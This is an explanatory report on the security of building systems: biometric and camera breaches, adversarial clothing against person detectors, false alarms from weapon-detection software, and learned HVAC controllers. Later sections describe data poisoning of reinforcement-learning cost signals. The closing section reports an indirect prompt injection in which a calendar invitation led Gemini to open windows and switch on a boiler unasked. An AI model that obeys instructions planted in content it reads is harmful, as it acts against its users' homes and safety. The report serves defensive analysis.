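The best-known public case of exposed access control data involved BioStar 2, a web-based platform from the South Korean company Suprema. Administrators use it to control who may enter which areas, and it recognises people by face and fingerprint. On 5 August 2019, researchers working for vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, found much of the BioStar 2 database unprotected on the internet. vpnMentor's *Data Breach in Biometric Security Platform Affecting Millions of Users* (2019) describes 27.8 million records, or 23 gigabytes of data, including more than a million fingerprint records, face images, logs of who entered where, and unencrypted passwords for administrator accounts.

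The researchers contacted Suprema on 7 August and got little response until they reached its French office. The company closed the hole on 13 August, and vpnMentor published the next day. Suprema said it had taken steps to address the issue and would act on "any definite threat", according to Identity Week's *Firm claims data breach in biometric security platform*. Nobody has shown that criminals found the data first, and vpnMentor reported no case of anyone using it to open a door. The site guessed from 1.5 million installations that tens of millions of people might be affected, and it had an interest in reporting a large number. The evidence about fingerprint records is firmer, since the Belgian employment agency Adecco reported the breach to its national regulator, with about 2,000 employees' fingerprints involved.

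The regulator's commissioner said this was worse than a leak of passwords because a person can change a password but not a fingerprint, according to *Belgian DPA to Further Investigate Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. Someone whose right index fingerprint has leaked can enrol another finger, at most nine times, but has only one face. A leaked print also affects every other system where its owner enrolled the same finger, including systems unrelated to Suprema.

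The thief still needs to turn the data into something a reader will accept, and liveness detection matters at this step. Some months after the exposure, Rascagneres and Ventura mentioned leaks from a biometric company as a reason to ask how easily someone could copy a finger. They concluded that it takes a lot of patience and fails completely on some devices.

Changing the database would be much easier for an intruder than copying a finger. According to vpnMentor, an intruder using the exposed administrator accounts could have added a new user, or replaced an employee's fingerprint with their own, and then edited the logs. The intruder would then present a real, living finger that matched the stored template, so the error rates in this section would be irrelevant. This damage would be easier to undo than the theft of a million fingerprints, which nobody can take back, because the owner could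 restore the old records from a backup and enrol people again.

vpnMentor advised Suprema to store a hash, a scrambled value that nobody can convert back into the original. That works for passwords because the user types exactly the same thing every time. Two scans of one finger always differ slightly, and an ordinary hash of each would look entirely different, so the reader could never find a match. Researchers have designed scrambled templates that tolerate small differences, but encrypting the templates and keeping the key on a separate machine is simpler. A building that checks one claimed identity has another option, which is to keep each person's template on their own badge. An intruder then has no central collection to steal, although they could still add a new person to the list of those allowed in.

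### From phones to doors

All the recent DHS tests ran on consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. NIST used stored images, and Rascagneres and Ventura used small personal devices. None of these tests included a wall-mounted face or fingerprint reader, so a building owner has to work out which results would apply to one.

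In some ways a door should be safer than a phone. The manufacturer chooses the camera and can add infrared light or a depth sensor, which phone app makers can't count on every phone having. Good built-in lighting would solve much of the problem that Howard and colleagues found. An attacker also has to stand in front of the reader, perhaps under a surveillance camera or in view of a receptionist, but can attack a stolen phone at home.

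A limit on failed attempts is much harder to enforce on a door reader than on a phone. A phone has one owner, so it can demand a PIN after five failures and inconvenience only that person. Hundreds of people share a door reader, and if it shut down after five failures, anyone could lock out the whole floor by deliberately failing five times. If people present a badge along with their fingerprint or face, the system can block the one badge that keeps failing. A reader that searches the whole database has no claimed identity to block, so it can only slow down or alert a guard. This is a second reason, besides false matches, to ask for a badge at any important door.

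Age is probably the largest difference between the tested systems and those installed in buildings. The 2026 tests used vendors' current products, and phones get software updates and last a few years. Building equipment stays in service much longer, and a fingerprint reader installed in 2013 may still be guarding a server room. It would have been designed when phone makers were just learning that their sensors needed to resist copied fingerprints. An owner can't judge that reader's resistance from a 2025 certificate for a newer sensor, even one from the same manufacturer, and would have to ask for test results for the exact model and software version installed.

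## Cameras and automatic video detection

The office block probably has a camera in the corridor outside the server room, as well as a face reader at the door. The camera sends its video over the network to a recorder or to the vendor's cloud servers. Because no guard watches every screen all day, a trained model increasingly picks out the moments that a guard should look at. An intruder can attack the accounts and networks that carry the video, or try to fool the model that decides when to raise an alarm. Hackers have often broken into real customers' accounts and networks, but the evidence for fooling the model comes almost entirely from experiments.

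### The Verkada breach

Verkada is a Californian company that sells cameras, door controllers and sensors, which customers manage through a web platform called Command. On 8 and 9 March 2021, hackers broke into Verkada's systems through a server that its support staff used for routine jobs, such as correcting a camera's exposure. Verkada's *Summary* of the incident says that someone had misconfigured the server, exposing it to the internet. The server held a support administrator's credentials, which the hackers used to log in to an internal page where support staff could act as if they were a customer.

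Verkada found no evidence that the hackers had reached its store of customer passwords, and they did not need those passwords. Its chief executive, Filip Kaliszan, wrote in a letter quoted in Security On Screen's *Verkada updates customers on hack* that the stolen credentials bypassed the company's authorisation system, including two-factor login. Long passwords and two-factor login therefore gave customers no protection from this attack. Elisa Costante, a security expert, told Fortune (2021) that she was troubled that such an unsophisticated hack had exposed so much data.

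The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, says the hackers had access to more than 150,000 live cameras. Verkada counts only cameras that may have sent a picture, even a small preview, to the hackers' browser, and puts the number at no more than 4,530, in 68 organisations. Another 29 organisations had images exposed on the support server, bringing the total to 97 of about 6,000 customers.

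The smaller number favored Verkada, which admits that its logs were too limited to show exactly how much live video the hackers watched. Its worst-case estimate is a median of four minutes per camera. The larger number is the better guide for an owner choosing a vendor, because the smaller one was limited only by what the hackers were curious to see.

The cameras the hackers could open included some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics, according to the FTC. They also ran 15 searches for images of people, using a feature meant to help customers find someone in their recordings. Because the same platform managed cameras and doors, they may also have had access to data from the door systems of eight customers, including badge credentials. Verkada found no sign that they had altered recordings or tampered with the door controllers.

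One customer was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which had the cameras at its office entrances and in its main corridors. Cloudflare's *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (2021) reported that the hack had affected only the cameras. The company's internal systems followed a "zero trust" model, in which a device gains no privileges just by being on the office network. But Cloudflare had to shut down its cameras everywhere to stop the intruders, which left it unable to see into offices that had been closed for almost a year.

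The FTC announced its settlement with Verkada in August 2024. It alleged that the company had failed to require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customer data adequately and control access to its network. According to The Record, a security news site, the complaint also alleged that Verkada had not fixed weaknesses after an outside consultant assessed its security in February 2021, a few weeks before the breach. The proposed order required a security programme with outside audits. It also included a $2.95 million penalty for marketing emails that broke anti-spam law, but no fine for the poor security.

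### Bigger numbers since

In late 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people over the hacking of 120,000 cameras in homes, businesses, hospitals and saunas (The Star, *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say*, 2025). The Verkada hackers could have opened more cameras than this, but they opened far fewer. The suspects exploited weak security such as easily guessed passwords and reportedly worked separately, according to TechCentral.ie's *South Korean authorities arrest four over hack of more than 120,000 security* (2025). Yoon (2025), in *120,000 private cameras hacked, used to record sexual content*, gives 63,000 cameras for one suspect and 70,000 for another, which adds up to more than the total, presumably because both hacked some of the same poorly protected cameras.

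A flaw in a shared cloud service could expose even more. In 2026 a researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, found weaknesses in the platform of Meari Technology, which makes baby monitors and security cameras. Consumer Reports puts the number of affected devices at up to 1.1 million. They are sold under more than 300 brand names, according to TechRepublic's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws*, so an owner who bought two brands to spread the risk might still have depended on one platform. There is no known mass attack that used these weaknesses.

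In other cases intruders did get in. SecurityInfoWatch's *Hunt.io Research Highlights Remote Access Risks for IP Camera Deployments* (2026) describes more than 14,000 compromised cameras. Two months later, Ukraine's computer emergency team warned that hackers had broken into cameras and recorders made by the Chinese company Dahua, apparently through the manufacturer's cloud service. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras*, reports that a firewall in front of the device did not prevent this. The Ukrainian team did not say how many devices were affected. The hackers changed settings and added accounts for themselves, which goes beyond watching because someone who controls a camera's settings may be able to cause a loss of view.

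In the most serious reported use of hacked cameras, the Financial Times reported in 2026 that Israel had used Tehran's traffic cameras to track the bodyguards of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before the strike that killed him. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. Lawfare adds that one camera showed where guards and drivers liked to park. Ordinary offices don't face that kind of enemy, but their corridor cameras also record people's routines, the information that made the Tehran video valuable.

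Stealing a camera does less damage than a breach like Verkada's, in which a single support login opened the cameras of thousands of customers. In September 2026, hackers extracted 1.6 million images from a stolen Flock Safety licence-plate camera, but they did not breach the company's cloud network, according to an expert quoted in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy after hackers breach* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

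### Why a detector can miss a person in plain view

A person detector finds people in the picture without identifying them, unlike the face readers at doors. It proposes boxes around parts of the picture, gives each box a confidence score for "person" and reports those above a threshold, often 0.5. Someone walking down a corridor might score 0.92, so the software draws a box around them and alerts a guard.

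The score comes from combinations of shapes, edges and textures that the model learned to associate with people from a great many labelled photographs. The model was never given a rule that people have heads and legs, and it has no separate check that an object of human size is moving at walking pace. Researchers can design a printed pattern that lowers the score, perhaps to 0.3, so that the software draws no box around the person. A guard who looked at the recording would see the person at once, but the software gives nobody a reason to look. Such a pattern is called a physical adversarial example.

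*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, KU Leuven, Belgium, 2019) is the best-known early demonstration of hiding a person from automatic video detection. A person holding a printed card in front of the body could usually avoid detection by YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, although not in every scene. The demonstration covered only that detector, which later models have long since replaced, and the card was conspicuous to human observers.

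The experiment with the card, like most later ones, tested only people facing the camera, according to *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025). That paper used printed clothing instead, filmed the wearer turning in circles and repeated the test at several distances. Against Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector, the clothes succeeded 99.22% of the time on average when the detector had no special defence, and the rate changed little with distance. One set of clothes also beat several published defences, which suggests that the defences share a weakness.

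*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) makes more modest claims about viewing angle. Success was consistently high when the wearer faced the camera, but only "acceptable" at 30 degrees to either side. Each combination of distance and angle got 20 trials, so the individual rates are rough. If 18 of 20 trials succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. "Transferable" means that a patch also works on models other than the one it was designed against, which matters because an intruder seldom knows which model a building runs.

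Camera height also differs between laboratories and buildings, where most surveillance cameras look down. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested cameras mounted at 3 metres indoors and 5 metres outdoors, and found no significant difference in attack success. Height alone therefore does not seem to be much of a defence.

The same paper shows why success rates in this research can overstate the danger to a building. It counts a detection as failed if the detector's confidence is 0.5 or less, the category is wrong, or the box overlaps too little with the person's true position. A badly placed box is a poor result in a benchmark, but it can still alert a guard.

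Video also gives the detector many chances. If the clothes fooled it in 99.22% of frames and frames were independent, the wearer's chance of staying hidden for 100 frames would be 0.9922^100, or about 46%. Real frames are far from independent, because a person who fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next. Many systems also wait for several detections in a row before raising an alarm, to avoid false alarms, and this helps the wearer. The published rates are therefore hard to convert into a chance of getting down the corridor unnoticed, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an intruder doing so in such clothes.

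### Evolv and the weapons it missed

Detectors also fail when nobody is trying to deceive them. The best-documented example is Express, a walk-through scanner sold by the Massachusetts company Evolv Technology. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) says that Express uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. Like the camera software, it is used to identify which people guards should check.

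In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its Express scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. It alleged that the scanners had missed a seven-inch knife used in a school stabbing while flagging harmless items, according to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*. Evolv had also advertised a 70% saving on staff. The company agreed to a proposed order that banned unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts, so the allegations never went to trial.

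One school district's response to a stabbing is perhaps better evidence. Education Week (2023) reported that a student there stabbed a classmate in October 2022 with a knife that the Evolv scanners had apparently missed. The district replaced the high school's Evolv scanners with airport-style metal detectors and bag scanners. Students took longer to get in, but administrators were more confident that the new machines would find a knife. The district kept the Evolv scanners in its elementary and middle schools.

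### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, software that searches video from their existing cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School, who was holding an empty Doritos bag while waiting for a ride home after football practice.

The human check worked at first. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported it to the school's police officer anyway. The first police arrived at 7:23, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told WMAR (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*) that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him and handcuffed him.

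Maryland's inspector general for education later found that the principal had missed the cancellation after opening the alert on a phone and enlarging the image of the student's hand, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet. Anyone viewing the alert that way could overlook the text message cancelling it. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get such alerts, which seems right, because the extra recipients had no role beyond staying informed.

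Accounts differ on what caused the software's error. An Omnilert spokesperson mentioned the lighting on the bag, while the inspector general pointed to the position and angle of the hand. The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which does not consider race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded. He also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which is a question about the principal's decision rather than the software.

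Similar false alarms have occurred at other schools. A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, where a search found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security in Baltimore County* (2025). ZeroEyes, a competitor, has human analysts confirm every alert, but its staff let through an alert that identified a clarinet as a gun at a Florida school, TechSpot reported. In another district, a toy gun, a theatre sword and a colour guard's rifle triggered alerts, according to Education Week (2025).

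Missing a real gun can be much worse than raising a false alert. Omnilert was running at a Nashville high school when a student opened fire there, but it raised no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Undark's *As more schools turn to AI weapons detection, questions persist* (2026). ZeroEyes announced more than 1,000 confirmed detections of real guns in a press release carried by Police Magazine, *ZeroEyes Marks Successful 2025 Highlighted by Rapid Growth, Expanded Partnerships* (2026). The count may well be true, but it is little evidence of accuracy without the number of false alerts and missed guns. Lawmakers have not waited for better data, and by March 2026 there was a Georgia bill about weapons detection in schools and similar proposals in other states (Education Week, 2026).

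### What a small error rate does to a guard

False alarms pile up because nearly everyone who walks past is harmless. Suppose a scanner at a large site checks 5,000 people a day, one person in 100,000 carries a weapon, and the scanner catches 90% of those. It then raises a genuine alarm about once every 22 days. If a guard needs two minutes to check an alarm, about what the reviewers in Baltimore County took, the false ones work out like this:

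| Harmless people flagged | False alarms a day | Time spent checking | False alarms for each genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 8 hours 20 minutes | about 5,600 |
| 1% | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 10 minutes | about 110 |

Even the scanner in the bottom row, which correctly clears 99.9% of harmless people, gives the guard more than 100 false alarms for every real one. Detecting threats on camera is harder because the software checks many pictures of the same people. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools. If software checked one picture a second from each camera for eight hours a day, it would check about 274 million pictures daily, and one mistake per 100 million would still produce nearly three false alarms a day.

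Baltimore County's real figures look much like the bottom row. Omnilert has sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Some of the others may have correctly detected a gun that was there legitimately, such as a police officer's, but the people who check the alerts still learn to expect that the next one almost certainly won't be a threat.

Alarm fatigue is when people get so many alarms that they check them more slowly and less carefully, or stop checking them. Most research on it concerns nurses and hospital monitors, and there is little evidence on security guards. If a scanner detects 90% of weapons but the guard takes only half of its alarms seriously, together they stop 45%. A scanner that detects only 60%, but sounds few enough alarms that the guard takes them all seriously, would stop 60%.

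At Kenwood, the reviewers looked at the alert promptly and the principal took it too seriously, so this was not alarm fatigue in the usual sense. Target's security staff, who let correct malware warnings pass in 2013, are a closer example. The guard in the office block has the same problem and fewer colleagues to help.

### Which failure to worry about

For most buildings, fooling the model is probably the least of the three problems. Tests show that it can work, and that it works better than it did in 2019, but the intruder has to come in person, wearing conspicuous clothes that staff might remember. There are easier ways to get past a camera. The Nashville gunman, for example, needed no special pattern because the gun was not visible to the cameras.

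Account takeovers have done far more documented harm than clothing designed to evade detection, and they scale in a way that clothing can't. However, they mainly harm the people on the video, and neither the Verkada hackers nor the Korean suspects are known to have used the cameras to enter a building. Owners also have limited control over this risk, since Verkada's customers could have done everything right and still been exposed.

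When staff stop trusting the alarms, security suffers even without an attacker. The other two failures also get worse, because a tired guard is less likely to notice an oddly dressed stranger or a camera that has stopped working. Owners can reduce this problem by measuring how many alarms turn out to be real and by sending alarms to fewer people. If they instead cut staff to get a saving like the 70% Evolv promises, fewer people are left to check the same number of false alarms.

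## What changes when the controller is learned

Software that spots people on camera alerts a guard, who can look before acting, but a learned controller sends its output directly to equipment, so a mistake can warm a server room before anyone checks. The evidence is mixed on whether the older rules are preferable. Learned control gives an attacker some new options, but in some respects it copes with false readings better than a simple rule would.

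### Learned control in real buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built software that recommended how to run the cooling in Google's data centres, and staff carried out the recommendations. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced the next step, in which the software controlled the cooling directly while operators supervised it, as ITOps Times reported. According to the trade site Cooling Post, the software took a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then chose the actions predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety limits, and the data centre's own control system checked them before carrying them out.

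*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed account of learned control in ordinary buildings. It describes live experiments that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a provider of building management systems. One site was a university plant that cools several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software takes an action, receives a score and comes to prefer actions that score well. Here the score was the energy the plant used, and lower was better.

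The learned controller and Trane's written rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the learned controller used about 13% less energy at the complex and 9% less at the university. Trane had tuned its rules before the test, so the savings might be larger at a neglected plant.

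The same survey counts this as two field experiments rather than a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because it found no public first-hand source confirming it. Luo and colleagues, many of them DeepMind staff, come close to providing one by describing their algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The label hardly matters to an attacker, since trained models issue the commands either way. Luo and colleagues also list much smaller live trials, including one in a single office room, one on a floor, and one that controlled the hot water in 20 houses. Most of the research they reviewed had tested controllers only in simulation.

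Language models have reached building systems mainly as assistants that answer questions. *LLM-based Question-Answer Framework for Sensor-driven HVAC System Interaction* (2025) presents a research example for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). It describes an earlier test in which general-purpose models such as GPT-4 lacked the specialist knowledge for an HVAC designers' exam, though much stronger models have since replaced them. In homes, assistants already control devices too. Google's Gemini assistant can operate lights, thermostats and locks, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) tested what text from a stranger could make it do.

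### Fifty readings instead of one

The thermostat loop in the meeting room depends on one reading. Luo and colleagues built a controller that used 50, selected from 176 available measurements. More readings give an attacker more places to interfere, but each reading usually has less effect on the controller's decisions.

Suppose a rule multiplies one reading by 1 to get its command, and a learned controller adds up 50 readings, each multiplied by 0.1. The table shows how far the command moves when the readings are wrong:

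| What is wrong | One-sensor rule | Fifty readings |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading, by 0.2 in the same direction | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A single reading, by 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Every reading, by 0.2 in random directions | 0.2 | about 0.14 |

The learned controller is five times as sensitive as the one-sensor rule to small errors that all push the same way, but only one-tenth as sensitive to one large error. Ordinary sensor noise mostly cancels out, so its typical effect, shown in the last row, is smaller than for the one-sensor rule. With these weights, an attacker who shifts each reading they control by the same amount would need to control more than ten readings to move the learned controller further than the one-sensor rule.

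Which row applies depends on the attacker's access. Someone with a warm lamp can change the reading of one thermostat, and in that case the learned controller is the safer of the two. Someone who controls the connection between the BMS and the model could change all 50 readings at once. An error of 0.2 degrees also looks like normal sensor error, while a room that reads five degrees too warm stands out on the facilities manager's floor plan.

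In a real model, the weight given to one reading depends on the others, and training can leave the model very sensitive to some particular combination of small changes. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a learned controller malfunction. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) applies this idea to agents that control electrical loads on a power system, a task close to a building controller's. But nobody has demonstrated such an attack on the cooling of an occupied building.

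The controller in the live experiments had some protection against strange inputs. Luo and colleagues trained ten neural networks of identical design from different random starting points, and the controller penalised any action on which their predictions differed. Networks often disagree about situations unlike those in their training data, so odd readings would tend to push the controller towards familiar actions. The protection is only partial, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

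### Learning to cope with false readings

Training can also make a controller more tolerant of bad sensors. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, built such a controller and tested it in simulation. It uses three neural networks. The first predicts the current room temperature from the last 20 sets of readings and commands. The second compares that prediction with the sensor's reading and picks the more believable one. The third sets the air flow based on the chosen temperature, the weather and the forecast. A room can't warm by 15 degrees in a minute, so the second network rejects a wildly false reading and the air flow is unaffected.

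Xu and colleagues simulated a building with one zone and another with four, in the August weather of Riverside, California. The aim was to keep every zone between 19 °C and 24 °C. At each simulated minute there was a fixed chance that a random temperature between 10 °C and 40 °C would replace the true reading. The table gives the rate at which each zone of the larger building left the comfort range when 80% of readings were false:

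| Zone | Ordinary learned controller | Fault-tolerant controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 48% | 4% |

The ordinary learned controller did badly, which supports the worry about learned control. The extra networks repaired nearly all of the damage, but the fault-tolerant controller's energy cost rose by 24% in this test. Xu and colleagues say that the cost does not increase much, which is truer of their one-zone building, where it rose by about 8%, than of the larger one.

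The protection was weaker when false readings lasted several minutes. With a 10% chance each minute of a five-minute false reading starting, zone 4 left the comfort range 18% of the time, compared with 43% under the ordinary controller.

This is good evidence that a learned controller can be made to tolerate false readings, but Xu and colleagues didn't test a thermostat, so they don't show that the learned controller does better than one. Their false readings were also easy to reject, because they were random jumps of many degrees and the networks had met the same kind of jump in training. A steady error of one degree would be far more believable. The training data came from the first eight days of operation, which Xu and colleagues assume were free of faults and attacks.

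A steady sensor error did turn up, unplanned, in the live experiments. The sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F (1.1 °C) higher than the sensor on the main water pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. A rule that set the chiller to 45 °F would have produced water at 43 °F and wasted energy. The learned controller set it to 47 °F and got 45 °F at the pipe. It had learned the difference from the data, without anyone recalibrating a sensor.

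The controller corrected the chiller's sensor because it treated the main pipe's sensor as accurate. If the main sensor had drifted, the controller would presumably have adjusted to its wrong reading just as readily.

### A controller nobody can read

An intruder can read a written schedule as easily as the facilities manager can. A trained model is harder for both to interpret, so it isn't obvious which of them benefits when a model replaces the schedule.

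With a learned controller, the defender loses an easy way to notice trouble. Trane's rules held the set point for the condenser water, which carries heat out of the chillers, at one value, so anyone who saw it move would have had a reason to ask why. The learned controller moved it constantly and usually kept it lower, which was one of the ways it saved energy. In 5% of its decisions, it also tried an action that looked promising but uncertain, to learn from the result. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 14 experiments a day. An operator who sees an odd set point can't easily tell whether it comes from an experiment, an energy-saving choice or an intruder. This is an inference from how the system works, and nobody has measured whether operators notice intrusions later when a learned controller is running.

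Even the model's builders had trouble seeing what it had learned. An early version predicted energy use well but ignored the actions it was supposed to choose between. Trane's rules had nearly always made the same choices, so the model could do well on the old data using weather and demand alone. The usual accuracy scores did not reveal this, but Luo and colleagues found it by checking the model against a few dozen relationships that engineers already knew, such as that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They fixed it partly by choosing the model's inputs more carefully and partly by training only on data from days when the learned controller was running, although they had about ten times as much data from the rules.

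With those checks, an owner can learn some of what they would learn from reading a rule. But the checks required a team from DeepMind, Google and Trane, and the owner of a six-storey building doesn't have a team like that.

The owner can read the limits on the controller. Its commands had to satisfy 59 constraints, some of them simple ranges, such as keeping chilled water between 40 °F and 52 °F (4 °C and 11 °C). The software discarded any command outside the limits before choosing among up to 100,000 that remained, and the BMS also had safety checks. So the model is unpredictable only within a range that people set. This protected the plant with the learned controller better against bad settings than the rule-based freezers in France, which apparently accepted a setting of 150 °C.

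The limits were hard to write because facility managers had never had to list them in mathematical form. Some of the first versions contradicted each other, so no command was allowed. Another 24 limits applied to readings, such as the temperature of the water after cooling, and the controller could meet these only as far as its predictions were right. Luo and colleagues found that it met them about as often as Trane's rules did.

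Unpredictability is a problem for the attacker too. An intruder who wants a particular room to go cold needs to know how the controller will respond to a false reading, and can work that out much faster from a schedule on a screen than from a neural network.

### Learning from false data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback from which a model learns. A controller that keeps training in service can be poisoned, at least in theory, while a fixed rule can't because it doesn't learn. Most of the published theory concerns attacks on the score the controller learns from, which researchers call the cost signal. In the cooling experiments the cost was energy use, so the signal came from power measurements.

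Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied what happens when someone falsifies this signal. They worked with Q-learning, a standard method in which the controller keeps a table. For each situation and each action, the table holds the total cost to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. After each step, the software moves the entry a little towards

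cost now + β × (lowest entry for the next situation)

where β, a number below 1, sets how much future costs count. With β = 0.9, a steady cost of 10 per step adds up to a total of 100.

Their main theorem limits the damage:

largest error in the table ≤ largest falsification of the cost ÷ (1 − β)

Huang and Zhu (2020) call this the "No Butterfly Effect" theorem in a later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, because small falsifications of the costs can't cause large errors in the table. If β is 0.9 and no reported cost is off by more than 0.2, then no entry is off by more than 2.

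Suppose that on a cold morning the table lists 100 for gentle heating and 104 for full heating, so the controller heats gently. Reversing that choice means closing the gap of 4, which takes an error of at least 2 in one of the two entries. An attacker who falsifies each step's cost by less than 0.2, or 2% of a normal cost of 10, can therefore never reverse it, whatever else they know. Huang and Zhu call this range the robust region.

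The zone shrinks when two actions are nearly tied. If the entries were 100 and 100.1, false costs would only have to exceed 0.005. But a near tie means the wrong action costs hardly more than the right one, at least by the measure in the table. This is less reassuring if that measure leaves out something that matters, such as wear on a pump.

Above the threshold, false costs can teach the controller a behaviour of the attacker's choice, and Huang and Zhu give the exact conditions under which this works. In some systems, the attacker needs to falsify the costs in only some situations. *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) extended the analysis to a common model of continuous control. Again, a small falsification had a bounded effect, and no falsification could teach certain behaviours. But a bounded effect can still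 be harmful, and in the paper's numerical example, changing the cost data by 2.296% was enough to steer a simulated vehicle into a dangerous position.

All of this assumes a good deal of access. The 2019 paper sorts attackers by what they know:

- An omniscient attacker knows how the whole system responds to every action, and every true cost.
- A peer attacker knows what the controller knows.
- An ignorant attacker sees only the past costs.
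- A blind attacker sees nothing.

An attacker must be omniscient to work out the smallest falsification of the cost signal that teaches the controller a chosen behaviour. The 2020 chapter assumes an insider who can see everything the controller sees. Both papers concentrate on what they call stealthy attacks, in which the same action in the same situation always produces the same false cost. This consistency lets the learning settle down, and Huang and Zhu consider such attacks hard to detect. However, someone who compares the reported energy use with the electricity bill might still notice them.

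The theorems don't transfer directly to the cooling controller. They cover a table with a finite list of situations, while Luo and colleagues used neural networks that predict average power over the next 15 minutes. If no power reading is wrong by more than 5 kW, the average is not wrong by more than 5 kW either, but there is no comparable guarantee for a neural network trained on many slightly false averages.

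The difference from a rule that seems most important to me in practice is persistence.

The cooling model retrained every day on all the data collected so far. False readings from a single night would stay in the training data after the intruder had gone, until somebody found and removed them, whereas a rule that reads one sensor recovers soon after the sensor does. The system recorded around 300 examples a day, so one bad day would be only about 3% of a month's data. Luo and colleagues checked their data and found missing values, stuck sensors and physically impossible readings, some of which only close monitoring revealed. Such checks catch broken sensors more readily than plausible false readings.

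The demonstrations of poisoned cost signals are numerical examples, such as the vehicle and a water reservoir. None of them involves a building.

### The vendor's cloud

Few owners will train their own models, so a learned controller usually connects the building to another company's servers. Google's data-centre system ran in the cloud, and Luo and colleagues expected learned control to spread through building management systems that already have a cloud connection. An intruder in the vendor's systems could send bad commands to every customer, much as one support login at Verkada gave intruders access to the cameras of thousands of organisations.

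This risk is real, but it predates learned controllers. Vendors have had remote access to rule-based equipment for decades, and attackers targeted the French blood service's cold rooms through a refrigeration supplier. The learned system in the live experiments was in some ways better protected than those cold rooms, because its commands were recommendations and Trane's rules stayed on site as a backup. The plant returned to those rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a set margin or produced no permitted command. Either company could also switch the controller off by hand, and it stayed off until Trane switched it back on.

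If an attacker cut the connection, the owner would therefore lose the 9% or 13% saving and little else, provided that the old rules still worked. After five years of learned control, they may not. The chillers may have changed, the person who wrote the rules may have left, and nobody will have looked at the rules in the meantime.

The old system stays in place, so an owner chooses between rules alone and rules with a model on top. Every weakness of the old controllers remains, including unauthenticated protocols, and the model and its connection add more.

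### Text that works as a command

A thermostat can't misread an email. A language model can, and this is the one point on which rule-based control has no equivalent weakness.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that current models don't reliably separate the instructions they should follow from other text they are given. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which places instructions in the model's input. *AgentVisor* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In the direct form, the user is the attacker and types the instructions. In the indirect form, the user is honest, and the instructions are in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email.

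Nassi and colleagues used indirect prompt injection against Gemini, which could both read a user's calendar and control devices in the home. They put instructions into a calendar invitation, and Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming meetings. In the conversation that followed, Gemini opened the windows of a flat, switched on its boiler and turned on its lights, though the user had asked for none of this.

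The study used real devices controlled by a product that the public was using, which makes it much stronger evidence than a simulation. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. An outsider would have needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar would have had to be set to accept invitations from strangers.

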